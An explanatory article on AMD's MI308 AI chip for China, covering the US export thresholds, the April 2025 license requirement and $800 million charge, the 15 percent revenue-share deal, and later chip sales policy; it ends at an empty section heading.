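# AMD's MI308 chip for China: the April 2025 US license requirement and the 15 percent revenue share

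## The MI308 and the export limits it was designed to meet

The Instinct MI308 is a data-center chip for artificial intelligence that the American company Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) made for the Chinese market. AMD derived it from the much faster MI300X of 2023, reducing the computing power to meet US export limits. AMD sold the MI308 in China until April 2025, when the US government began to require an export license for it and for the H20, a comparable cut-down chip from AMD's larger rival Nvidia. AMD booked about $800 million in charges as a result. In August 2025 both companies agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China, and AMD received some licenses under that arrangement. The legality and wisdom of the payments have been disputed ever since.

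### What an accelerator does and why exports are limited

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized in the arithmetic that AI models use. A language model consists largely of stored numbers, called weights, and running it means multiplying them by other numbers that represent the text. An accelerator spreads these multiplications over thousands of small arithmetic units, while an ordinary processor does relatively few at a time. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. Fast links to neighboring chips let a model too large for one accelerator run on several.

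The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licenses, first restricted such chips with a rule in October 2022. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, that China was using advanced computing systems "to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making". A year later, BIS put more weight on AI, writing in the Federal Register (2023) that China sought advanced chips to develop AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

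The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded both of two limits, one on computing performance and one on the speed of its links to other chips, so a chip could comply by staying under either one. Nvidia could no longer ship its A100 and H100 accelerators to China, so it released the A800 and H800. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), these were basically the same chips with slower links and, in the H800's case, less capacity for the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific computing. They kept their full computing power for most AI work.

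### The October 2023 thresholds

BIS closed that route in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in the Federal Register, rewrote 3A090, the entry for AI chips on BIS's control list, as two paragraphs, .a and .b. The new limits took effect on November 16, 2023, the National Law Review reported. BIS replaced the link speed criterion with "performance density" to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of one restricted chip, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

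The revised entry rests on two quantities:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = peak dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable chip area, in square millimeters

The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so a chip that does 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers will often do 200 trillion on 8-bit ones. Multiplying the speed by the bit length makes the two comparable. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. "Dense" means that the speed is measured without skipping multiplications by zero. Many accelerators can skip some of these, and manufacturers like to advertise the doubled speed that results, but it doesn't count under the rule. The applicable area is the area of the logic silicon made with modern,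 non-planar transistors.

Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, set out the values at which each paragraph begins to apply. Rearranged by TPP, and with the equivalent 16-bit speed added, they look like this:

| TPP | 16-bit operations per second | Density at which 3A090.b applies | Density at which 3A090.a applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | 300 trillion or more | – | any |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 150 to under 300 trillion | 1.6 | 5.92 |
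| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 100 to under 150 trillion | 3.2 | 5.92 |
| under 1,600 | under 100 trillion | none | none |

Paragraph .a is stricter than paragraph .b. For chips in paragraph .b, BIS provided an exception that let exporters notify the agency in advance instead of applying for a full license.

The density test allows a physically larger chip to do more arithmetic. A single piece of silicon of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest that chipmakers can print in one go, has to stay under a TPP of 2,400 to escape both paragraphs. At 2,400 its density would be 3.0, far above the 1.6 threshold that applies from that point on. A package with 2,000 square millimeters of applicable silicon, spread over several pieces, could go up to a TPP of 3,200 before its density reached 1.6. A chip would need more than 3,000 square millimeters to come right up to the 4,800 line and still escape.

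### How far AMD had to cut

The MI300X is nowhere near these limits. AMD lists it with 304 compute units, the blocks that hold the arithmetic circuits, and a peak clock of 2,100 megahertz. In a 2024 conference presentation, *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture*, the AMD engineers Alan Smith and Vamsi Alla gave the number of dense 16-bit operations that each unit completes per clock cycle as 2,048. The peak follows directly:

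304 × 2,048 × 2.1 billion = 1,307.4 trillion operations per second

Multiplying the MI300X's 16-bit throughput by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900. The 8-bit figure gives the same result because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This TPP is more than four times the 4,800 threshold, so the export limit applies regardless of the chip's performance density.

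A chip under the export limit can do at most 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. AMD therefore had to cut the MI300X's peak arithmetic speed by at least 77 percent, by switching off compute units, lowering the clock, or both. At the full 2,100 megahertz, at most 69 of the 304 units could stay on. With all 304 units running, the clock would have to drop to about 480 megahertz.

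Chipmakers routinely switch units off. The MI300X has eight compute dies, the separate pieces of silicon that do its arithmetic. AMD's white paper on the design describes 40 units on each die, two of them disabled so that a die with a small manufacturing flaw remains usable. AMD could disable more units for a Chinese version without a new design. The MI300X's construction may also have helped AMD with the density test, because the compute dies sit on top of other dies that hold memory cache and connections. Both layers use non-planar transistors. If BIS counts both as logic silicon, the package has a large applicable area and therefore a low density.

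How AMD divided the cut is less clear. AMD's public specification table covers its data-center accelerators from the MI6 to the MI355X but omits the MI308. The code of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, contains a hardware identifier for an "AMD_Instinct_MI308X", separate from the MI300X's, but no performance figures beside it. Some hardware databases list the MI308 with the MI300X's 304 units and 1,307 trillion operations. Those figures cannot be right, because they put the MI300X over the limit, and AMD was able to sell the MI308 in China without a license.

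The best available figure for the MI308 is its memory size. In December 2025, TechNode's *Alibaba reportedly plans to order more than 40000 AMD MI308 chips*, drawing on the Chinese outlet Icsmart, reported that the chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM3, the same type and amount as the MI300X. The table below compares the two AMD chips with the H20. The MI300X figures come from AMD, and the H20 figures are widely reported. In the MI308 column, only the memory size is a reported specification, and the arithmetic figures are ceilings calculated from the export rule.

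| | MI300X | MI308 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (dense) | 1,307 trillion | under 300 trillion | 148 trillion |
| 8-bit operations per second (dense) | 2,615 trillion | under 600 trillion | 296 trillion |
| TPP | about 20,900 | under 4,800 | about 2,370 |
| Memory | 192 GB | 192 GB (reported) | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | unconfirmed | 4.0 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 896 GB/s | unconfirmed | 900 GB/s |

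The H20 shows how closely a designer can fit a chip to these thresholds. Its TPP is just over 1 percent below 2,400, and with about 814 square millimeters of silicon, its density is 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. The MI308's actual arithmetic speed could also be well below the ceiling in the table. If AMD had wanted to avoid paragraph .b as well as paragraph .a, it would have had to keep the chip below 300 trillion operations per second to meet the density test, unless the chip's applicable area exceeded 3,000 square millimeters.

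### Why memory bandwidth matters

None of the 2023 thresholds refers to memory. BIS later added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory, to the same entry, but according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, it does not apply to memory packaged with a processor. AMD could therefore keep the MI300X's memory in the MI308 without bringing the chip closer to a limit.

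This matters because of the way a language model writes. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each new token the chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights from memory, use each of them once, and then start over for the next token. Consider a model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, 70 gigabytes in all. On a chip with the MI300X's bandwidth, the upper limit for one user is

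5.3 trillion bytes per second ÷ 70 billion bytes per token ≈ 76 tokens per second

The arithmetic is small by comparison. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 140 billion operations, and 76 tokens per second take under 11 trillion operations per second. A chip just under the export line could do nearly 600 trillion per second. If the MI308 kept the full 5.3 terabytes per second, which nothing public confirms, it could serve a single user as fast as the MI300X does, with less than a quarter of the arithmetic capacity. The H20's 4.0 terabytes per second limit it to about 57 tokens per second. These speeds are theoretical maximums, and real systems fall short of them, partly because the chip also has to read stored data on the conversation so far, which grows with the length of the text.

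The lower arithmetic capacity matters when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can read the weights once and use them to compute the next token for a whole batch of users, so the arithmetic per reading rises with the size of the batch while the memory traffic for the weights stays the same. On the simple model above, the MI300X could serve nearly 250 users at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck. A chip at the export ceiling with the same bandwidth would reach that point at about 57 users, and the H20 at 37. A company that runs a popular chatbot would therefore need more of these chips to serve the same number of customers.

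The time needed to read a prompt also depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, because it can process all the tokens together. A 10,000-token prompt would require about 1.4 quadrillion operations with the 70-billion-weight model. At peak speed, that would take the MI300X roughly half a second, a chip at the export ceiling 2.3 seconds and the H20 4.7 seconds. Training is similar because the text already exists and the hardware can process large amounts of it in parallel.

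The thresholds restrict training far more than text generation, which matches BIS's stated aim. In a passage quoted by Export Compliance Daily, the agency said the 2023 revision was needed to catch chips that fell below the earlier limits but were still useful for training. An accelerator with limited computing power and plenty of fast memory was the natural product to build under such a rule.

### The MI308 against the H20

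The H20 was the obvious alternative for Chinese buyers, but on paper the MI308 had much more memory. Its 192 gigabytes can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight, which takes 140 gigabytes, and leave 52 gigabytes for long conversations. TechNode reported this use, with a single card running a 70-billion-parameter model on long texts. The H20 cannot hold that model at 16 bits, so its owner has to split the weights between two chips or reduce them to 8 bits. TechNode also put the MI308's price at around $12,000, roughly 15 percent below the H20's, or about half as much per gigabyte of memory.

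AMD's specifications overstate its chips' performance in practice, however. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites independent tests in which the MI300X reached only about 620 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than half of its advertised 1,307 trillion, and was slower than Nvidia's H100 despite a higher nominal peak. The survey attributes this to the immaturity of ROCm, AMD's software for programming its accelerators. Because TPP depends on the theoretical peak, two chips with the same TPP face the same export limit even if one gets much less done. The MI308 may have had less of this problem than the MI300X, since it can be easier to keep a chip's units busy when it has fewer operations to schedule. But a buyer who moved from the H20 would still have had to leave Nvidia's CUDA, the software for which most AI developers write their programs.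 In return, AMD could offer a lower price and twice the memory.

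## The April 2025 license requirement and the $800 million charge

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to export the MI308 to China, although the published limits had not changed. BIS can do this because its control list is only one of the ways it restricts exports.

### How BIS can control a chip below the thresholds

The underlying statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It gives the president authority over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and BIS administers the act through the Export Administration Regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Some of these regulations restrict a product because of its performance, as entry 3A090 does for AI chips, and others because of what a buyer might do with it. A chip that is too slow for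 3A090 can still need a license because of its expected use.

One such provision is section 744.23, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Under paragraph (a), an exporter needs a license for many kinds of chips if it knows they are going into a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). The regulations define a supercomputer by the capacity of the whole system: at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet. A buyer can therefore build one from slow chips by installing enough of them. At the widely reported peak of 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second for Nvidia's H20, about 4,550 chips would reach the 32-bit threshold.

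But exporters often don't know what a customer will build, and paragraph (b) covers those cases. BIS may inform a company that it needs a license because there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" one of the listed uses. This power extends to "any item subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), so BIS can use it regardless of the chip's total processing performance and performance density. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give such a notice to an individual company. A written notice must follow an oral one within two working days.

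Trade lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) describes them as letters notifying individual companies of a license requirement. They are much faster to issue than a published rule. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out that BIS takes time to develop new controls, and that Chinese companies may stockpile chips if they see the controls coming.

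BIS can also withdraw a requirement quickly. In 2025 it told makers of chip design software that they needed licenses to sell to China, then lifted the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms.

Designing a chip to stay within the published limits gives a company like AMD only partial protection. In its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, AMD warns investors that BIS might not agree that a product below the thresholds needs no license, and that later regulations might control it anyway.

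### The notices to Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia's securities filing of April 15, 2025 contains the fullest public description of the new requirement. The government told Nvidia on April 9 that it needed a license to export the H20, or any other chip that reached the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two. On April 14 the government said the requirement would stay in effect indefinitely. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China.

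These measures differ from the 2023 thresholds, which limit computing performance. The April notice to Nvidia targeted the fast memory and links that the company had kept in the H20. If the MI308 has the full memory bandwidth of the MI300X, which exceeds the H20's, it would also meet the criteria in that notice. AMD has not published the technical measures in its own notice. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls covered the H20, the MI308 "and their equivalents".

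BIS very probably imposed the requirement through individual letters. The law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote in its *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) that the requirements "appear" to rest on "is informed" letters to Nvidia and AMD. The firm thought BIS had likely used the letters to act quickly and prevent stockpiling while it worked on a new policy.

The legal basis is also an inference, since neither company cited section 744.23 in announcing the requirement. Paragraph (b) is the most likely source because the reason Nvidia reported closely follows its wording. However, paragraph (b) refers to exports to "a certain end-user", while the April requirement applied to every customer in a group of countries. Such letters can nonetheless cover sales to a whole country, according to Miller & Chevalier.

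Some public evidence supported the supercomputer concern. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued on April 15 that Chinese firms were probably already building such systems, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity. The think tank wrote that the internet company Tencent had already installed H20s at a site where it trained a large model, which very probably violated existing supercomputer rules. It also thought that the supercomputer on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model was likely in breach.

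The Tencent example directly concerns the H20. The DeepSeek example is weaker evidence for restricting that chip, because DeepSeek used the H800, which BIS had already restricted in 2023. Neither example involves AMD. The argument for including the MI308 seems to have been that it could serve the same purpose as the H20.

A license requirement still allows sales if BIS grants a license. But if section 744.23 was the basis, BIS would normally apply a presumption of denial to applications to ship to D:5 countries. The section has exceptions, such as when a foreign-made product that needs no license does the same job. Still, the Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" exports, so AMD had good reason to expect that it might not sell the chips at all.

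### AMD's filing of April 16

AMD told investors about the requirement in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the type of report that US-listed companies use for significant events. The report carries the date April 15, when AMD finished its initial assessment, and AMD's general counsel signed it on April 16. The substance fits in one paragraph:

- **Product:** AMD said that the requirement applied to its MI308 products, and named no others.
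- **Destinations:** AMD would need a license for exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to D:5 countries. It would also need one to supply companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places.
- **Licenses:** AMD expected to apply, but gave "no assurance" that the government would grant them.
- **Cost:** AMD expected charges of "up to approximately $800 million in inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves".

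The requirement also covered the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China, so AMD needed a license to deliver MI308s to a Chinese cloud company's data center in Singapore, for example. AMD's shares fell 7.6 percent in after-hours trading following the news of the controls, Fortune reported.

### Why unsold chips became a cost at once

A chipmaker normally records its inventory as an asset, valued at what it cost to make. That cost becomes an expense only when the company sells the chips, so it appears alongside the revenue. But if the company no longer expects to recover the cost, US accounting rules require it to write the inventory down before any sale, to the amount it can realistically get for the chips. The difference reduces profit in the quarter of the write-down.

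The MI308 was particularly exposed to this because AMD had reduced its performance for China, and customers in most other countries could buy the full MI300X or something newer. The chips AMD could not send to China therefore had no obvious second market.

Purchase commitments raise a similar problem. AMD does not make its own chips and has to order well ahead. Its finance chief, Jean Hu, told analysts in May that lead times were "really long" and that AMD had to start building in the spring for sales in the third and fourth quarters. AMD's quarterly report describes orders for wafers and for substrates, the bases on which chips are mounted, that the company cannot cancel or can cancel only with significant penalties. A company does not usually record such an order as an expense before delivery, but it has to book the expected loss immediately if the materials are for a product it cannot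 sell.

Lost sales do not appear in the accounts at all. Suppose that AMD has made a chip for $100 and plans to sell it for $190:

| | Chip sold as planned | Chip cannot be sold |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190 | $0 |
| Cost | $100 | $100 (inventory charge) |
| Gross profit or loss | $90 profit | $100 loss |

AMD ends up $190 worse off than it had planned, which is the price of the lost sale. That amount already includes the $100 charge. Adding AMD's $800 million charge to its estimate of lost revenue would therefore count some of the damage twice.

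The charge was an accounting entry, not an $800 million payment. AMD had typically already paid for finished stock or owed its suppliers for it, and would pay for outstanding orders as they came due. If it received licenses, it could still sell chips whose cost it had already written off, and it later sold some of them.

### The second quarter of 2025

AMD booked the charge in the second quarter of 2025, though some press reports place it in the first. The first quarter ended on March 29, before the government had notified Nvidia. AMD (2025) reported an adjusted gross margin of 54 percent for that quarter, with no MI308 charge, and included the $800 million in its outlook for the next quarter. The confusion may come from Nvidia, whose first fiscal quarter ran until April 27 and included its H20 charge.

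Gross margin is the share of revenue that remains after the cost of sales. AMD's adjusted version leaves out some items, mainly the amortization of assets from acquisitions, but includes the MI308 charge. AMD (2025) published the second-quarter margin both with and without the charge. The table also adds $800 million back to the two operating results.

| Second quarter of 2025 | As reported | Without the charge |
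|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7,685 million | $7,685 million |
| Adjusted gross profit | $3,326 million | $4,126 million |
| Adjusted gross margin | 43% | about 54% |
| Operating result, whole company | $134 million loss | about $666 million profit |
| Operating result, data center segment | $155 million loss | about $645 million profit |

The charge accounts for the operating loss, but not for all of the decline in the data center segment's earnings. The segment earned $743 million in the same quarter of 2024, about $100 million more than it would have earned in the 2025 quarter without the charge. AMD also attributed the decline to higher research and development spending.

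AMD still reported net income of $872 million for the quarter, up from $265 million a year earlier, mainly because it released $853 million it had set aside for uncertain tax positions. The release followed an Internal Revenue Service decision unrelated to the MI308. AMD also reported record free cash flow.

Nvidia first estimated its H20 charge at up to $5.5 billion but booked $4.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). That was about 10 percent of its revenue for the quarter, almost the same proportion as AMD's. The Next Platform's *China Export Controls Whack AMD Datacenter GPU Business* (2025) argued that the controls had hit AMD disproportionately hard. The charges support that view only when compared with quarterly data center revenue, where AMD's charge equaled about 25 percent and Nvidia's about 12 percent.

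### How much revenue AMD lost

AMD told analysts on a May 6, 2025 call that it expected the license requirement to reduce revenue by $700 million in the second quarter and by about $1.5 billion over the year (AMD, 2025). Chief executive Lisa Su said that most of the impact would fall in the second and third quarters, with very little in the fourth, because AMD had already planned to focus by then on its newer MI350 chips and on customers outside China.

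The estimate leaves about $800 million of lost revenue for the second half of the year. The inventory charge happens to be the same size, but it measures the cost of stock and orders rather than the revenue AMD no longer expected from sales.

The Next Platform took the $800 million of inventory to be the source of the $1.5 billion in lost sales, which would imply a gross margin of about 47 percent on the MI308. That is plausible, since Hu said the chip's margin was at the low end for AMD's data center accelerators. But AMD did not link the two amounts in this way on the call, and some of the lost sales may have been of chips it had not yet ordered.

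The lost revenue was manageable for AMD as a whole. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ put it at nearly 5 percent of the $31.03 billion in revenue that analysts were forecasting for 2025. AMD's actual revenue that year was about $34.6 billion, which lowers the share to a little over 4 percent. China accounted for roughly a quarter of AMD's total revenue, according to RTÉ, so most of AMD's business there was in products other than the MI308.

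The effect on AMD's AI business was much larger. An analyst on the May call put AMD's 2024 sales of data center accelerators at more than $5 billion, so the lost $1.5 billion equaled up to 30 percent of that total. Su still expected accelerator sales to grow strongly in 2025 as a whole, but acknowledged that they would not grow year over year in the second quarter.

AMD applied for licenses, but the government was still reviewing the applications when the company published its second-quarter results on August 5. AMD's third-quarter revenue forecast of about $8.7 billion included nothing from MI308 sales to China.

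## The 15 percent revenue share and the sales that followed

In mid-July 2025, three months after imposing the license requirement, the government began to reverse its policy on the MI308. AMD announced that the Commerce Department would move the company's license applications forward for review, and that AMD would resume shipments once it had licenses. Nvidia said at the same time that it had received assurances about its H20 chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to the trade talks over rare earth magnets.

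The Financial Times revealed on August 10 that both companies had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the two chips in China in return for their licenses. President Trump confirmed the deal the next day. He said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent, and Huang had negotiated it down to 15.

AMD's sales took longer to resume. In its third-quarter results, published on November 4, AMD said it had received some licenses, but it had sold no MI308s to China in the quarter and included none in its fourth-quarter forecast. Lisa Su told analysts AMD was still working with customers to gauge demand. In early December she said AMD was prepared to pay the 15 percent on the chips it shipped.

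### How the payment was meant to work

The chipmaker, not the Chinese customer, pays the US government, and the 15 percent is calculated on revenue rather than profit. On an MI308 sold for the reported price of about $12,000, AMD would owe $1,800 and keep $10,200.

The 15 percent payment is taken from revenue, so it takes a much larger share of profit. If AMD's gross margin on the chip is 47 percent, as The Next Platform's reading of the April losses implies, AMD makes $5,640 on a $12,000 sale before the payment, and the government takes nearly a third of that profit. AMD would lose money on any newly made chip with a gross margin below 15 percent. But it had already made or ordered many of the MI308s and had few other buyers for them, so it was much better off keeping $10,200 per chip than leaving them unsold.

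The details are mostly unknown. Shortly after the announcement, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. Nvidia told investors later in August that officials expected to receive "15% or more" of revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had published no regulation to codify this. The public announcements also left out several terms that a contract would normally settle:

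- whether revenue means the invoiced price or the amount left after discounts and returns
- whether the payment falls due on shipment, on delivery or when the customer pays
- which government account receives the money

It is also unclear whether AMD has paid anything. Its fourth-quarter MI308 sales were about $390 million, and 15 percent of that would be $58.5 million. If AMD deducted the payment before reporting that sales figure, customers would have paid about $459 million and the government's share would be about $69 million. If AMD treated the payment as a cost, it would lower gross profit but not revenue.

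AMD could have included an unpaid bill for either amount in the $957 million of "other accrued expenses and liabilities" it had at the end of 2025, without showing it separately.

### The first sales

| Quarter | MI308 sales to China | 15 percent of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | none | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $390 million | $58.5 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $100 million (forecast) | $15 million |

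The fourth-quarter figure comes from AMD's annual results, and the forecast from its February 2026 call with analysts, as reported by MarketBeat. Su said on the call that AMD had worked with the administration to get licenses for the fourth-quarter sales, and that the orders dated from early 2025, before the license requirement. AMD forecast no China revenue from its AI chips beyond the $100 million because the situation was too changeable.

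At $12,000 each, $390 million would pay for about 32,500 chips, and sales from the two quarters together would pay for about 41,000. That is close to the size of an order the press attributed to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. In December 2025, TechNode put the order at more than 40,000 chips, while Wccftech's *NVIDIA, AMD Are Back in China Once Again*, citing the news service MLex, put it at up to 50,000. Alibaba may have been the main buyer, but the evidence is weak because the price is only a reported one, and Su's remark about early 2025 orders suggests that at least some of the sales predate the plan described in those reports.

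Actual MI308 sales from the first quarter of 2026 onward are harder to establish. AMD's total revenue that quarter was $10.25 billion, well above its forecast of about $9.8 billion, but its segment accounts do not separate the MI308 from other data center products. For the second quarter, AMD attributed data center revenue growth mainly to its EPYC server processors and newer MI350 accelerators. In explaining that quarter's results, it mentioned the MI308 only to note that the 2025 charge had lowered the year-earlier figures.

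### Why profit rose by more than the sales

The licenses also let AMD reverse part of the $800 million inventory charge. In the fourth quarter of 2025, it released about $360 million of the reserves it had set aside for MI308 stock and related costs, which left a net charge of about $440 million for the year. AMD said the release and the MI308 sales together added $430 million to gross profit, $40 million more than the revenue from those sales.

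This looks impossible at first because a company cannot normally earn more gross profit on a product than customers pay for it. AMD had already booked the cost of these chips as a loss in the second quarter, so almost the whole sale price counted as profit. But even if the chips had no remaining book cost, the profit could not exceed $390 million.

The other $40 million must therefore have come from reserves on something other than the chips AMD sold that quarter. The original charge also covered purchase commitments, and AMD could reverse an expected loss on those once it had a use for the materials. It may also have released reserves on finished chips that it now expected to sell in 2026. US accounting rules allow a company to reverse a write-down on unsold stock later in the same fiscal year if the stock regains its value.

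The figures also show roughly what costs AMD set against the sales:

| | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| MI308 revenue | $390 million |
| Reserve release | + $360 million |
| Costs of the sales before the release (implied) | − $320 million |
| Effect on gross profit | $430 million |

Without the release, the sales would have produced a gross profit of about $70 million, a margin of 18 percent. That is low even for a chip whose margin AMD's finance chief had described as at the low end for its accelerators, and it is well below the 47 percent implied by the April figures. A 15 percent payment booked as a cost would explain some of the gap, since removing that $58.5 million would raise the margin to 33 percent. This is weak evidence that AMD recorded the payment as a cost, because discounts or extra expenses from the long delay could have had the same effect.

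The release and the sales raised AMD's adjusted gross margin for the quarter from about 55 percent to 57 percent.

### The 2026 policy for faster chips

While AMD was making these sales, the government opened the Chinese market to much faster chips. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with similar treatment for AMD. BIS put the policy into a rule on January 13, 2026. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) explained that the agency would review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case if they met certain security requirements. Previously, exporters had faced a presumption of denial.

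BIS limited this treatment to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has the same peak arithmetic speed as the MI300X, so its TPP is about 20,900, less than half a percent under the limit. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have set the limits specifically to include the MI325X.

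Applicants also had to show that the exports would not reduce the chip supply for US customers and that the Chinese buyers had compliance and screening procedures, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). An independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported that shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold in the US, and that the government would take up to 25 percent of the revenue.

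The government collects this larger share through a tariff. On January 14, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for most domestic uses, including US data centers. Because the chips are made in Taiwan and the export rule requires testing in the United States, chips bound for China must first enter the US, where the importer pays the duty on entry. Unlike the 15 percent revenue share, the tariff has a published legal text, a collecting agency and a definite time of payment, and it applies to the declared value of the import rather than to later sales revenue.

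The January measures probably left the MI308's terms unchanged, although the White House confusingly named the MI308 as an example of a chip subject to the tariff. The tariff proclamation itself covers chips in two narrow ranges of performance and bandwidth. One fits the H200, and the other, with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, fits the MI325X. The MI308's TPP must be below 4,800, so it falls in neither range. The new licensing rule does not clearly apply to the MI308 either, because the chip's license requirement very probably came from a letter to AMD rather than from the control list entry whose review policy BIS was changing.

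But the policy made the MI308 less attractive, because a Chinese company with access to the MI325X would get more than four times the MI308's maximum computing power and 256 gigabytes of memory instead of 192.

### The House committee's records

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential. But on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish data on the chips covered by the January policy. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported totals of 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved.

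BIS approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That was about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals cover the H200 and the MI325X, so they don't show how many MI308s AMD sold.

EconoTimes named the buyers of 572,000 of the approved chips. Grouped by parent company, they are:

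| Chinese company | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

The four AMD approvals total 300,000 chips, about a third of all those approved and roughly nine times the number of MI308s that would account for the fourth-quarter revenue at $12,000 each. The Tencent figures agree with the committee's summary, which gives 150,000 for that company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent is on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the committee's concerns about possible smuggling fronts relate to Nvidia's applications.

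AMD may have received other approvals. The Standard's *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* reported that a subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft had permission to use AMD chips comparable to the H200. Kingsoft is not among the four AMD buyers in the table.

BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped" in its tables dated May 11, 2026. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few", J News Network reported, citing Reuters. Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said only that it complied with US export controls and did not say whether it had delivered any MI325Xs.

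### China's response

The Chinese government began discouraging purchases before AMD made its first licensed sales. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. In August, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. One of Bloomberg's sources said the guidance also affected AMD's accelerators, though it was unclear whether officials had mentioned the MI308 by name. Reuters reported in November that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips.

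This pressure seems to have hurt Nvidia more than AMD at first. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders had not come through because of geopolitical issues and growing Chinese competition. AMD's $390 million in sales over the following months shows that Beijing had not completely shut out American accelerators. AMD drew less attention from regulators than Nvidia did, and its customers had placed their orders before the dispute.

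The H200 met more resistance. By mid-May 2026 the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it, but Nvidia had delivered none and Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Lutnick said that China was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. He had an interest in blaming Beijing rather than the conditions his own department had attached to the licenses, but those conditions alone do not explain why approved companies failed to take delivery.

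These reports concern Nvidia, and there is much less evidence about AMD's MI325X. But ByteDance and Tencent had approval for both companies' chips, and a policy of reducing dependence on American technology would apply equally to AMD. The 300,000 AMD chips approved are therefore a poor guide to the company's likely sales.

By late 2026, AMD's data center business was growing quickly without much visible contribution from sales to China. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that the segment's revenue reached a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter. Another $390 million of MI308 sales would have been less than 5 percent of that.

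## The legal and policy dispute over the revenue share

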